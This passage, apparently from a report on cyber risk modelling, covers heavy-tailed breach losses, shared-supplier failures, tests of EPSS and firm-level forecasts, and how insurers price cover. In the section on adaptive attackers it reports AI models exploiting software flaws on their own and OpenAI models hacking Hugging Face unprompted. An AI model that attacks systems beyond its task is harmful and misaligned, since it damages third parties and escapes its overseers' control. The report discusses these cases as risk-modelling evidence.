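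The standard way to describe a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If no loss is smaller than some minimum, the chance that a loss exceeds a larger amount x is:

P(loss > x) = (minimum / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. The table shows how α affects losses when the minimum loss is $10,000. A 1-in-1,000 loss here is the amount that one incident in 1,000 exceeds, not one year in 1,000.

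| Tail index | Median loss | 1-in-100 loss | 1-in-1,000 loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14,000 | $100,000 | $316,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $1 million | $10 million | Infinite |
| 0.7 | $27,000 | $7.2 million | $193 million | Infinite |

The median less than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the 1-in-1,000 loss grows about 600-fold. So a firm that has had only ordinary incidents has learned very little from them about an incident that could ruin it.

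Sorting losses into bands, from $10,000 to $100,000, from $100,000 to $1 million, and so on, shows how the average can be infinite. With a tail index of 2, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band below but 100 times rarer, so each band adds only a tenth as much to the average and the sum soon levels off. With an index of 0.7, they are only five times rarer, so each band adds twice as much as the one below and the sum grows without limit.

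No real firm can suffer an infinite loss, so an analyst can cut the curve off at some maximum. But the average then depends mainly on that maximum. With an index of 0.7 and a maximum of $1 billion, the average loss is about $715,000. With a maximum of $10 billion, it is about $1.45 million. The higher maximum roughly doubles the ALE, and the analyst has to choose between the two without having seen a loss near either.

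Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Maillart and Sornette (2008) point out in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* that when the index is below 1, the total grows faster than the number of events, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous event. At 0.7, ten times as many incidents produce about 27 times the total loss, so the average nearly triples. In Malavasi and colleagues' data on companies that collected personal information without permission, the 113 losses average $55 million, but their spread implies that a single loss of about $5 billion makes up roughly four-fifths of the total. Without it, the average would be around $10 million.

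### How heavy are the tails?

Researchers have mostly measured the tail of data breach sizes by the number of personal records exposed, because record counts are easier to get than costs. Maillart and Sornette studied 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008 and found a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for breaches of more than about 70,000 records. The index was stable over those years and similar across businesses, universities, governments and hospitals.

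Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues later found that the tail had become heavier for breaches caused by outside hackers. Its index fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. A pure Pareto curve can't be right at such values. With an index of 0.35 and a minimum of 10,000 records, one breach in 1,000 would expose more than 3 trillion records, or hundreds for every person alive. The team found that a Pareto curve with a maximum fitted better. A lognormal curve fitted about as well as that one, and it has a finite average without anyone having to choose a maximum.

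*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) reports no significant rise in the size or frequency of US breaches over ten years, in a passage quoted by Schneier on Security's *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*. Edwards and his colleagues argue that heavy tails explain many alarming reports of worsening breaches, since one huge breach can make any year look like the start of a trend. According to Pacific Standard's *The Non-Rise of the Massive Data Breach*, their model put the average malicious breach at about 5,200 records in 2005 and 4,600 a decade later.

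The two findings are more compatible than they sound. Edwards and colleagues' average covers malicious breaches of every size, so it mostly describes ordinary ones. Wheatley and colleagues also found no rise in the overall rate of breaches above 50,000 records, but they found that hacks became more frequent, by about 8% a year for breaches of more than 10,000 records and 19% for those of more than a million. The typical breach can therefore stay the same size while the largest hacks, which are the greater threat to an insurer, become more common.

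It is less clear how heavy the tail of costs is. Malavasi and colleagues estimated the tail index directly from costs and got values mostly below 0.5, which implies an infinite average cost for nearly every industry and type of incident. But the cost per record falls as breaches get larger, which should make the tail lighter for costs than for records. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of this relationship. In one, cost grows with the number of records to the power 0.76. In the other, which includes larger breaches, the power is only 0.3. If the link between size and cost is exact, dividing the tail index for records by this power gives a rough index for costs. With an index of 0.35 for records, the first estimate gives about 0.46, which implies an infinite average cost, and the second gives about 1.2, which implies a finite one.

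Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for floods and other rare extremes, partly fixes this problem. The analyst picks a high threshold and fits a separate curve to the losses above it, so that thousands of small incidents don't determine the shape of the tail. Malavasi and colleagues use this method, and *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) combines it with an algorithm that models ordinary and extreme losses together. The method makes better use of the large losses on record, but estimates of losses larger than any on record are still extrapolations.

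Analysts can also stop relying on the average. In 2018 Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many personal records hackers would expose in the US in the second half of that year. Their average was 1.6 billion, but they emphasized the median of 0.5 billion and the roughly 5% chance that the total would exceed 7 billion.

An insurer can more simply limit its losses by writing a maximum payment into the contract. If it pays at most $2 million per incident, its average payment with an index of 0.7 is about $140,000, and it no longer needs to know whether the worst possible loss is $1 billion or $10 billion. The customer bears the rest of the loss and still needs to know how large it could be.

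### Failures that hit everyone at once

A failure that hits many firms at once, like the cloud failure described earlier, can ruin an insurer that could absorb unrelated failures with the same average cost. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure this year, about ten will fail in a typical year. If all 1,000 instead depend on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still ten a year, but all of them fail together about one year in 100 and none fail in the other years.

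Past records are particularly bad at revealing this accumulation risk. The supplier has a 90% chance of going ten years without failing, so a decade of data will probably show no failures at all. A mixture of the two cases is more realistic and in some ways worse. Suppose each firm has a 0.5% annual chance of a failure of its own, and the supplier has a 0.5% annual chance of bringing down all 1,000. Ten years of records will then most likely show about five failures a year, which looks like a well-measured rate but is half the true average.

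Insurers normally deal with uncertainty by taking on more customers. This works when failures are independent, because total losses become more predictable as the number of customers grows. But when customers share a supplier, its failure can cause them all to claim on the same day, so adding more of them increases the loss proportionally. Wheatley and colleagues describe research on a "non-diversification trap", in which losses are so heavy-tailed and closely linked that spreading the risk doesn't help and may make things worse.

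The available figures on real dependence are rough. Wheatley and colleagues cite a security company's survey in which 44% of 600 firms had at some point suffered a significant breach because of a vendor. Suppliers are therefore a common route for harm, but the survey did not measure how often one supplier's failure hits many customers at once. He, Jin and Li (2024), in *Modeling and management of cyber risk*, report an estimate that a cyber loss at any of the five most active US banks would spill over to others and impair 38% of bank assets on average. That figure comes from a model, since no such event has happened. Guo and colleagues looked for dependence between types of incident at the same organisation and found none once they had allowed for the organisation's characteristics. Their finding helps in pricing a policy that covers several dangers, but it has no bearing on a failure that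 hits many firms.

### A shared weakness in cryptography

A current example involves cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. These methods are more widely shared than any supplier. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they affect every system that relies on those methods.

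The companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They didn't name the affected methods and are withholding how they found the flaws. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

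A model built from past incidents would not have shown this danger, because a flaw that nobody has used produces no incidents. A modeller who wants to add it now does not know which methods are weak or how hard an attack would be, so any probability is close to a guess. The number of victims is easier to reason about, because an attacker who could break a common method could in principle use it against anyone who still relied on that method.

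The timing of the harm is also hard to model. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If someone copied a firm's files in 2026 and decrypted them in 2029, it would be hard to say which year's frequency should include the loss. New cryptography installed in 2027 wouldn't protect the copies.

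One advantage of depending on the same few suppliers is that repairs can spread as fast as failures. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed a faster switch to post-quantum standards. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the rest of the protection without doing anything. A model that counts shared suppliers only as a danger leaves out this benefit. The firms most at risk are probably those with old equipment that nobody updates.

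Insurers usually account for dependence with the catastrophe models described earlier, but those models still need a probability for each shared failure. In a stress test, the insurer needs no probability because it assumes that the failure has happened and works out whether it would survive. In the earlier example, the cloud failure cost the insurer $300,000 for each affected customer. If the insurer can afford to lose only $30 million at once, it should insure no more than 100 customers who depend on that provider, whether the chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%. Stress tests protect the insurer only against shared causes that somebody has thought to test. They also require it to know who its customers' suppliers are, and many insurers don't.

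### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike hurricanes, adapt to defences, so a safeguard can lose its value because it worked. The invented firm was considering a backup system that would cost $50,000 a year and save about $81,000 by halving the chance of a successful ransomware attack. If enough firms buy good backups, gangs have a reason to steal files before locking them and threaten to publish them, which backups do not prevent. If the system then reduced successful attacks by only a quarter, it would save about $40,000, which is less than it costs, even though the original estimate would have been accurate for the attackers at the time.

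A forecast based on past averages can be wrong even when the trend is steady. If large hacks become 19% more common each year, as Wheatley and colleagues found for those exposing more than a million records, the average of the past five years will be almost 40% too low for the coming year. Adaptation can also leave the frequency of incidents unchanged. Edwards and colleagues suggested that breaches may not have become worse because of the Red Queen hypothesis, an idea from biology that competing species have to keep evolving just to hold their position. The frequency of incidents stays flat if defenders and attackers improve at the same pace, but changes if either side improves faster.

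AI could end such a balance quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found and exploited software flaws on its own, to improve attacks on two cryptographic methods. Neither attack affected systems in use. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

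At least one incident also had no real precedent in the loss databases. In July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). An analyst can't use years of data on criminal gangs to estimate FAIR's contact frequency or probability of action for an AI system that nobody told to attack.

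Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported an open letter in August from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they have something to gain from alarm. Intelligence agencies, which don't sell such products, also gave a timescale of months in a statement reported in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Both warnings are predictions, and neither includes an attack frequency that could be used in a model.

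Defenders have the same AI tools, so it isn't obvious how far losses will rise. Suppose AI lowers the cost of attacks, and attempts on the invented firm rise from two a year to six. If each attempt still has a 5% chance of success and costs the firm $1.62 million when it succeeds, the average yearly loss triples to $486,000. If better defences cut the chance of success to 2%, the loss is about $194,000, not much more than the original $162,000, and the firm's old records are consistent with either outcome.

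Modellers could give recent data more weight, but serious incidents are so rare at any one firm that a short record provides almost no information. Malavasi and colleagues instead let their model's parameters change over time, which can capture a trend that has already begun but not the arrival of a new kind of attacker. They also describe how banks have long combined loss data with scenarios written by experts, who can take account of changes that haven't yet caused any losses.

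Cyber modellers have one advantage over people who model storms. Wheatley and colleagues point out that a firm can stage an attack on itself without great cost or damage. The invented firm could hire testers to attack its systems with the latest AI tools, then replace its old 5% with their success rate. It would have to repeat the test as the tools improved, and it would still have to guess how often real attackers will try.

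## How well have the models done when tested?

Bad records and adaptive attackers would matter less if the models' estimates were roughly right anyway. Researchers have seldom compared the estimates with later events to find out.

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) surveyed much of the work on quantifying security published between 1981 and 2008. He classified the methods by what they measured, what they assumed and how they had been validated, and found the validity of most "strikingly unclear". Many of the assumptions came from other fields and had little support from real security work. The assumption that failures are random, for example, often works for pumps but not for attackers, who choose when and where to strike. Verendel called quantified security a weak hypothesis because hardly anyone had checked it against data.

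In the blog post *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, Adam Shostack replied that Verendel's target was too broad. He argued that nobody can represent "health" correctly with numbers either, yet doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. He added that many useful things are not correct. He suggested testing narrower claims, such as whether measurement makes leaks of confidential information "less bad".

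This is a fair point, but it replaces one test with another. Doctors rely on blood pressure readings because people with high readings went on to have more strokes. A security metric would need similar evidence before anyone could call it useful.

A reader named Russell commented under the post that he had asked researchers why they tested so little. Some said they had simplified their models to make them solvable, and others said they left testing to somebody else. People in industry thought testing academic theories was a waste of time. Another reader, Cormac, predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion.

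*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reports a search for studies that linked safeguards to outcomes at real organisations facing real attackers. The search excluded work from before 2017 and found 18 studies, 11 of them from industry. Most of these test whether a safeguard is associated with fewer incidents, which is a narrower question than whether a whole risk model forecasts well. But any model that puts a value on a safeguard needs this kind of evidence.

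### Why protected firms can look less safe

Even a study with plenty of data can lead to the wrong conclusion that strong security makes incidents more likely. In the invented example below, strong security halves the chance of an incident for both large and small firms, but large firms attract more attacks and are more likely to have strong security.

| | Incidents with strong security | Incidents with weak security |
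|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large firms | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| 1,000 small firms | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All 2,000 firms | 165 of 1,000 (16.5%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that security makes firms less safe. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber risk, shows that real studies make this mistake. Simple comparisons have linked both higher security spending and installing updates to more break-ins.

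Their remedy is a causal model that separates a firm's security from the threat it faces (how hard attackers try) and its exposure (how much there is to attack). Nobody can observe these three factors directly, so researchers infer them from visible signs. Open connections to the internet might indicate exposure, and prompt software updates might indicate good security. Comparing only firms of the same size, as in the top two rows of the table, is a crude way of holding exposure constant. Woods and Böhme found that when studies account for threat and exposure, security does help explain which organisations get compromised. The effect is clearest in studies that use several signs of security, presumably because any single sign is a poor guide. For example, a firm may update its software promptly and still leave a database open to anyone.

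Differences in company size can hide the effects of everything else. In one study that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers, the number of internet addresses and domains that web-hosting companies managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. This is weaker evidence against the indicators than it seems, because a company that hosts ten times as many websites will tend to host more fraudulent ones however good its security is. A count of incidents mostly measures size, so a pricing model should probably use the incident rate among firms of a similar size.

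The same review reports that, among organisations hit by ransomware, 69% of those using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of the others. This is puzzling because a login check can't help a firm restore locked files. The likely explanation is that better-run firms use these checks and also prepare better for recovery. A model that attributed the whole difference to the login check would overestimate its benefit.

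Safeguards can also appear to increase risk because firms often buy protection after an attack. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey of Israeli companies and found that firms with more safeguards were more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year. The survey was compulsory, and 81% of the 2,500 companies that received it responded.

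To separate the effect of safeguards on attacks from firms' tendency to add safeguards after an attack, Gandal and colleagues used a government security directive from June 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about it, 384 said they had followed it fully. The researchers reasoned that these firms had mostly adopted their safeguards before the year the survey asked about. These firms had slightly more safeguards than the rest (15.8 of the 20 on the list, against 14.7), and fewer of them had dealt with an attack (42% against 49%). The researchers then adjusted for size, industry and other traits that attract attackers. They estimated that six basic safeguards, such as two-factor login and up-to-date software, cut the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest firms.

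That may well overstate what the safeguards do. The method assumes that following the directive reduces incidents only through the safeguards on the list. But a firm that works through more than 140 pages of instructions is probably careful in other ways too, and the calculation counts the effect of that care as an effect of the safeguards. "Incidents" here also include attempts that the security team stopped. Still, the result points in the opposite direction from the simple comparison, and a model built on that comparison would have implied that firms should buy less protection.

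### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

The best-tested forecasts in cyber security address the narrower question of which software flaws attackers will try to exploit. More than 25,000 new flaws became public in 2022, and companies on average fix only about 15% of their open ones in a month, so they have to choose which to fix first. Many rank flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, but a severe flaw in obscure software may never interest an attacker.

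More than 170 specialists develop the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), and its scores are free. It gives each published flaw a probability that somebody will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. EPSS therefore predicts attack activity wherever its sensors can detect it, not losses at a particular firm.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested the third version on events that came after its training data. They trained it on data up to October 2022, using 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as whether anyone had published code to exploit it and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. They then scored about 192,000 flaws as of 1 December 2022. Over the next 30 days, sensors around the world recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 of them.

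The researchers judged each method on coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a company would have fixed by following it, and efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that attackers later exploited. Fixing more flaws can raise coverage but usually lowers efficiency. The table gives the results at the cut-off that best balances the two. The ranking score in the last column covers every possible cut-off, and a perfect score is 1.

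| Method | Flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% | 0.05 |
| EPSS version 1 | 2.9% | 43% | 31.1% | 0.30 |
| EPSS version 2 | 4% | 45.5% | 44.8% | 0.43 |
| EPSS version 3 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% | 0.78 |

The comparison is a little unfair to version 1, a 16-variable model designed to fit in a spreadsheet. It was built to predict exploitation in the first year after a flaw's publication, but the test covered a single month. Even so, it reached about the same coverage as CVSS with roughly a fifth of the work. Version 3 of EPSS also required far less work than CVSS at higher coverage. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws by fixing 58% of all published ones. With version 3, it could have covered the same share by fixing about 7%.

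The probabilities were also well calibrated. When Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by predicted probability, the share that attackers tried in each group was close to the prediction. They also report a Brier score of 0.016, where 0 is perfect. The score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if attackers tried the flaw, 0 if they didn't). Low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers tried about 4% of the flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's score was less than half of that.

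EPSS needs updating to stay accurate. Version 3 had become slightly less accurate within two years, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, a post by Empirical Security, the company that now runs the model. Version 4 followed in March 2025. To cover about three-quarters of exploited flaws, a company ranking by CVSS would have had to fix 51% of published flaws, while one using version 4 would have had to fix about 6%.

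Version 5 of EPSS has been current since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 for ranking on data from 4 May 2026, against 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. These scores are not comparable with version 3's 0.78, because from version 4 onwards the makers also counted malware activity and detections on individual computers, so the later models had a different set of attacks to predict.

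All these results come from people who build EPSS, and outsiders have been more critical. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up the past EPSS scores of 1,226 flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have used. Only 20% had ever scored 0.5 or more before they entered the catalogue, and 22% had no earlier score. The researchers concluded that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor.

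The missing scores are a real weakness, since EPSS can't score a flaw that attackers discover before the public does. But the 0.5 threshold is too strict, because a company using version 3 to reach 82% coverage would have fixed everything that scored 0.088 or more. A flaw could score well below 0.5 and still be near the top of the list. The study also included scores from the two weaker early versions.

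Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared version 4 of EPSS with CVSS more fairly by selecting the same number of flaws with each. They took 38,368 flaws published from March to December 2025, reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. Over the following 180 days, only 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered the government catalogue. The EPSS selection included 16 of them and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 2.

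CVSS did badly partly because it has few distinct scores. In this sample 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8, and most of the places on its list went to the ones that came out earliest. A different choice among the tied flaws could have raised its catch to 9 at most, well short of 16.

In the first three months of 2026 the order was reversed. CVSS caught 4 of 11 flaws and EPSS caught 3, though CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken. Eleven events are too few to show that EPSS has lost its lead. More importantly, in both periods more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list. The catalogue is far more selective than the sensors, which record attempts on about 12,000 flaws a month, and the test excluded flaws that entered the catalogue in their first 30 days. EPSS is good at predicting widespread attack activity, but it missed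 most of these rarer cases, even in the larger sample, where it beat CVSS.

### Forecasts for machines and companies

A firm that wants to know its own chance of an incident needs forecasts about its own computers. In September 2026, Peters and Eian published one of the few attempts to test such forecasts week by week, using the machine-level framework described earlier. They usually measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine that had an incident scored higher than a randomly chosen machine that didn't. The AUC averaged 0.90 across the test weeks, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

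The reported accuracy of 99.87% means very little, because machines had an incident in only 0.134% of the weekly observations. A program that always predicted "no incident" would have been right about as often. The calibration error has the same problem. Predicted and observed rates differed by 0.094 percentage points on average, but forecasting zero for every machine would have given an error of only about 0.134 points. A better sign is that incident rates rose in proportion to the forecasts on average, although this varied from week to week and one week was clearly worse than the rest.

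The strongest predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before. Part of the model's success therefore comes from detecting trouble that has already started. This helps a security team decide which machines to check, but it is less useful to a firm that has had no incidents and wants to know when to expect its first.

The forecasts were much less accurate when the researchers added them up. The variance of the totals was about 37 times what it would be if incidents on different machines were independent. For a predicted total of 100 incidents, the typical error would be about 10 under independence, but a variance 37 times as large makes it about 60. Correcting the average forecast did not remove the problem. Something the model had no information about was affecting many machines together. Twelve weeks is also too short to include a rare, large attack.

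Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, worked with even less information. Companies that score cyber risk from outside usually scan the internet addresses that a firm owns, but millions of small firms own none and rent space from cloud providers. The researchers instead used a program to visit each firm's website and record which technologies it used, such as WordPress or Cloudflare, giving 1,013 features. They compared about 1,700 organisations that had suffered an incident in 2022 or 2023 with 3,971 others drawn from a list of popular websites. The AUC was 0.89, and it stayed about the same for 391 ransomware victims from 2024 that they had kept out of the training data.

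Some of that success comes from how the researchers assembled the sample. Many of the victims in one of their two incident databases were schools and universities, which were less common in the comparison group. For that database, a model using only each organisation's industry had an AUC of 0.91, almost as good as the 0.92 from website data alone. Website data added more for ransomware victims, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.81 for industry alone. When the researchers trained a model on one database and tested it on the other, the AUC fell to between 0.79 and 0.85.

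The program also visited the websites after the incidents, and a firm may well change its website after a breach, so the researchers avoid calling the result a forecast. When they repeated the test with archived pages from before each incident, the results got worse. They attribute the drop to gaps in the archive, which is plausible because results on live pages fell nearly as much when the model was restricted to the same reduced set of features. A proper test would collect pages now and check the model against incidents that happen later.

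An insurer could still use such a model, as long as it didn't read the output as a yearly probability. Roughly 30% of the organisations in the sample were victims, whereas the Cyentia Institute's older figure for small and mid-sized firms was about 2% a year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such firms, and 20 of them will have a breach this year. At a setting that catches 80% of victims and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, the model flags 212 firms, of which 16 have a breach. Most of the warnings are false, since under 8% of the flagged firms have a breach, but only 4 of the other 788 do, or about 0.5%. The flagged group therefore has about 15 times the risk of the rest, which is valuable to know even though the insurer can't tell which customers will claim.

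### Ranking, frequency and extreme losses

A model that ranks risks well can still be wrong about how often they occur. If every EPSS probability were halved, the flaws would stay in the same order and a company fixing the top 5% would fix the same ones, but the predicted number of exploited flaws would fall by half. The tests are most encouraging on ranking, which may be all a company with a fixed repair budget needs, but an insurer setting a premium also needs the frequency.

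Good frequency estimates so far come from settings with thousands of events to learn from, and even those estimates are for events that don't necessarily cause a loss. EPSS predicts exploitation attempts, and Peters and Eian predict security incidents, some of which may not be confirmed break-ins. To turn either into a yearly loss frequency for a firm, an analyst has to estimate how many of those events would do real damage, and none of these tests checks that estimate.

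Extreme losses are harder still, and none of the tests above measured a loss in money. Gandal and colleagues had survey answers about harm but couldn't use them, because only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. Woods and Böhme found that cyber losses, typical or extreme, are not exceptional, which gives modellers some reason to borrow methods from other kinds of risk. But that finding is about past losses, and it doesn't show that anyone's forecast of the next large one is right.

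Checking the probability of such a loss would take decades, for the reasons given earlier. Pooling records from many firms helps little with a failure at a shared cloud provider, because a year without an outage at the provider is one observation, however many customers it has. Modellers can check their cost predictions sooner, by comparing them with the claims that follow a shared failure, but a good match would be little evidence that they had the probability right.

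## Why do companies and insurers keep using them?

Many companies never started using these models. The paper *QuantTM* (2024) reports that few people who manage risks to computer networks quantify them, especially compared with banking and finance, and that practitioners object to the complexity of the tools. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) found that practitioners decline to use the field's conventional definitions of risk, and argues that those definitions neglect the attacker. The regular users of loss models therefore seem to be mainly banks, insurers and other large firms.

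Some of the reasons companies and insurers keep using these models depend on the estimates being at least roughly right. Other reasons would hold even if the estimates were worthless, so they are not evidence that the models work.

### What security managers say

For *Cyber threat*, James Crotty and Elizabeth Daniel of the Open University interviewed 16 senior practitioners, most of them heads of security or risk at financial firms. Every organisation used a risk matrix. Crotty and Daniel chose finance because criminals target it heavily and regulators watch it closely, so these organisations should be among the most likely to use quantitative methods. Some also used such methods to decide how much capital to hold against cyber losses, and others were investing heavily in data-driven methods, but even these saw a place for the matrix.

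The interviewees didn't fully trust either method. They spoke of the "false science" of matrices, which can show a "sea of green" (low-risk ratings) while exceptions to the firm's own policies accumulate unnoticed. For example, a firm that requires a second proof of identity at login might rate stolen passwords as a low risk, even though it has exempted 40 old systems one at a time. The interviewees knew that a matrix can look more rigorous than it is, but their firms made little effort to explain this to the executives who relied on it. As for numerical estimates, they complained that data are scarce, that attacks and fines change quickly, and that people can do a lot of analysis without much thinking.

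People who distrust numbers may still need them because some decisions are about amounts of money. A manager can use a risk matrix to decide which risks to accept and which to fix, but nobody can turn a rating of "high" into a capital reserve without estimating a loss. That need explains why the firms used numbers for capital, but it doesn't make the numbers right.

In *Modelling cyber risk*, the article in which JP Morgan's security chief called such loss estimates a guess at best, FAIR's supporters mostly claim only that it helps banks prioritise their defences. Suppose a bank guesses that stolen passwords cost it $8 million a year and website failures cost it $1 million. If the first guess is double the true figure and the second is half the true figure, passwords are still the bigger problem, at $4 million against $2 million. But the bank couldn't rely on the same guesses to decide whether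 to spend $6 million a year on preventing password theft.

Even the ranking can be wrong. A senior risk manager in the article argues that losses don't fall steadily as a bank adds safeguards, because one weak point can undermine the others. An employee who turns off anti-virus software to open an attachment, for example, can undo several safeguards. A model that estimates the benefit of each safeguard separately may therefore rank the wrong one highest.

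Expressing cyber risk in money also lets departments discuss it in common terms. *QBER* (2024), which proposes a simpler method, lists better communication with stakeholders among the aims of quantifying cyber risk. It rates FAIR as complex to use but highly popular. A security chief who wants $500,000 has to compete with a colleague who wants a new warehouse roof and can show what the leaks cost last year. Without a figure, the security chief may lose the argument even if the security project is the better investment. Security chiefs therefore have a good reason to produce a number, but they face the same pressure to do so whether or not the number is sound.

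Soo Hoo argues that models are useful because they let people dispute assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. This argument holds even when the assumptions are wrong. But the benefit depends on somebody objecting, and the interviewees worried that people would follow the output blindly.

### Why insurers can't avoid an estimate

A company can leave its cyber risk unmeasured, but an insurer implicitly estimates its losses when it prices a policy, with or without a model. Suppose it charges $80,000 a year for up to $2 million of cover and needs 40% of the premium for costs and profit, leaving $48,000 for claims. If the average claim is $800,000, the premium covers expected claims only if the customer's yearly chance of a claim is 6% or less.

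The policy limit and the capital reserve also imply estimates. The invented insurer from earlier covers 1,000 customers for up to $2 million each, so it could owe $2 billion in a year. If it has $100 million available for claims, it is assuming that no more than 50 customers will claim the full amount in the same year.

John Elbl, a cyber risk expert at the catastrophe modelling firm AIR, complained in *Modelling cyber risk* that many underwriters were "not doing any underwriting at all" and simply quoted a price for a given limit. AIR sells models as an alternative to this practice, but the complaint is reasonable. An underwriter who charges everyone the same is still estimating risk, by treating all customers as equally risky. That price will put off well-protected firms and attract careless ones, so the insurer may end up with mostly careless customers.

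An insurer can avoid all of this only by not selling cyber cover, but many do sell it. Global cyber premiums totalled nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re figure reported by S&P Global.

### How the models enter prices, capital and bonds

Licensed US insurers have to file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, covering 2007 to 2017. Sasha Romanosky explained in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many of the policies used a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the price for the customer's revenue, assets or industry, and the more sophisticated ones also considered its security.

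A simple formula of this kind might start with expected claims of $12,000 and a base price of $20,000, then multiply the price by 1.5 because the customer is a hospital and by 0.8 because its logins are well protected, giving $24,000. These adjustments divide the cost among customers, but they can't correct a mistake in the base. If expected claims are really $24,000, every customer pays about half what they should.

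The security questionnaires also had gaps, particularly about customers' suppliers, the source of accumulation risk. Insurers may have improved their formulas since 2017, but outsiders can see less of them. According to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), surplus lines insurers, which are exempt from some filing rules, now account for nearly two-thirds of US cyber premiums.

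Insurers need the upper part of the loss distribution to decide how much capital to hold. *Cygenesis* (2026), a report by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, compares an insurer's 1-in-200-year catastrophe loss with its shareholders' equity, the money its owners have at stake. If the invented insurer has equity of $1 billion and a modelled loss of $90 million, the ratio is 9%. The true loss could be five times as large without wiping out the equity. At a ratio of 60%, a true loss less than twice the modelled one could wipe it out. An insurer that doubts its model can therefore protect itself by selling less cyber cover.

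Howden Re also used a modelled loss curve to estimate how often cyber insurers should expect a year as bad, relative to their premiums, as 2005 or 2017 was for US property insurers, when hurricanes caused enormous damage. It estimated once every 10 to 18 years. Cyber insurers have not yet had a year close to that bad, but this is weak evidence against the curve, because even if the curve is right, the chance of going ten years without such a loss is about 35% to 56%.

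Insurers pass much of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. In a quota share contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both the premiums and the claims. Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026) reports that the average share was 47.1% on 1 July 2026. At that rate, the invented insurer would pay about $48 million of its $90 million bill for a cloud failure. The two companies can divide the bill without agreeing on how likely a cloud failure is, but each still has to judge whether the premiums are high enough.

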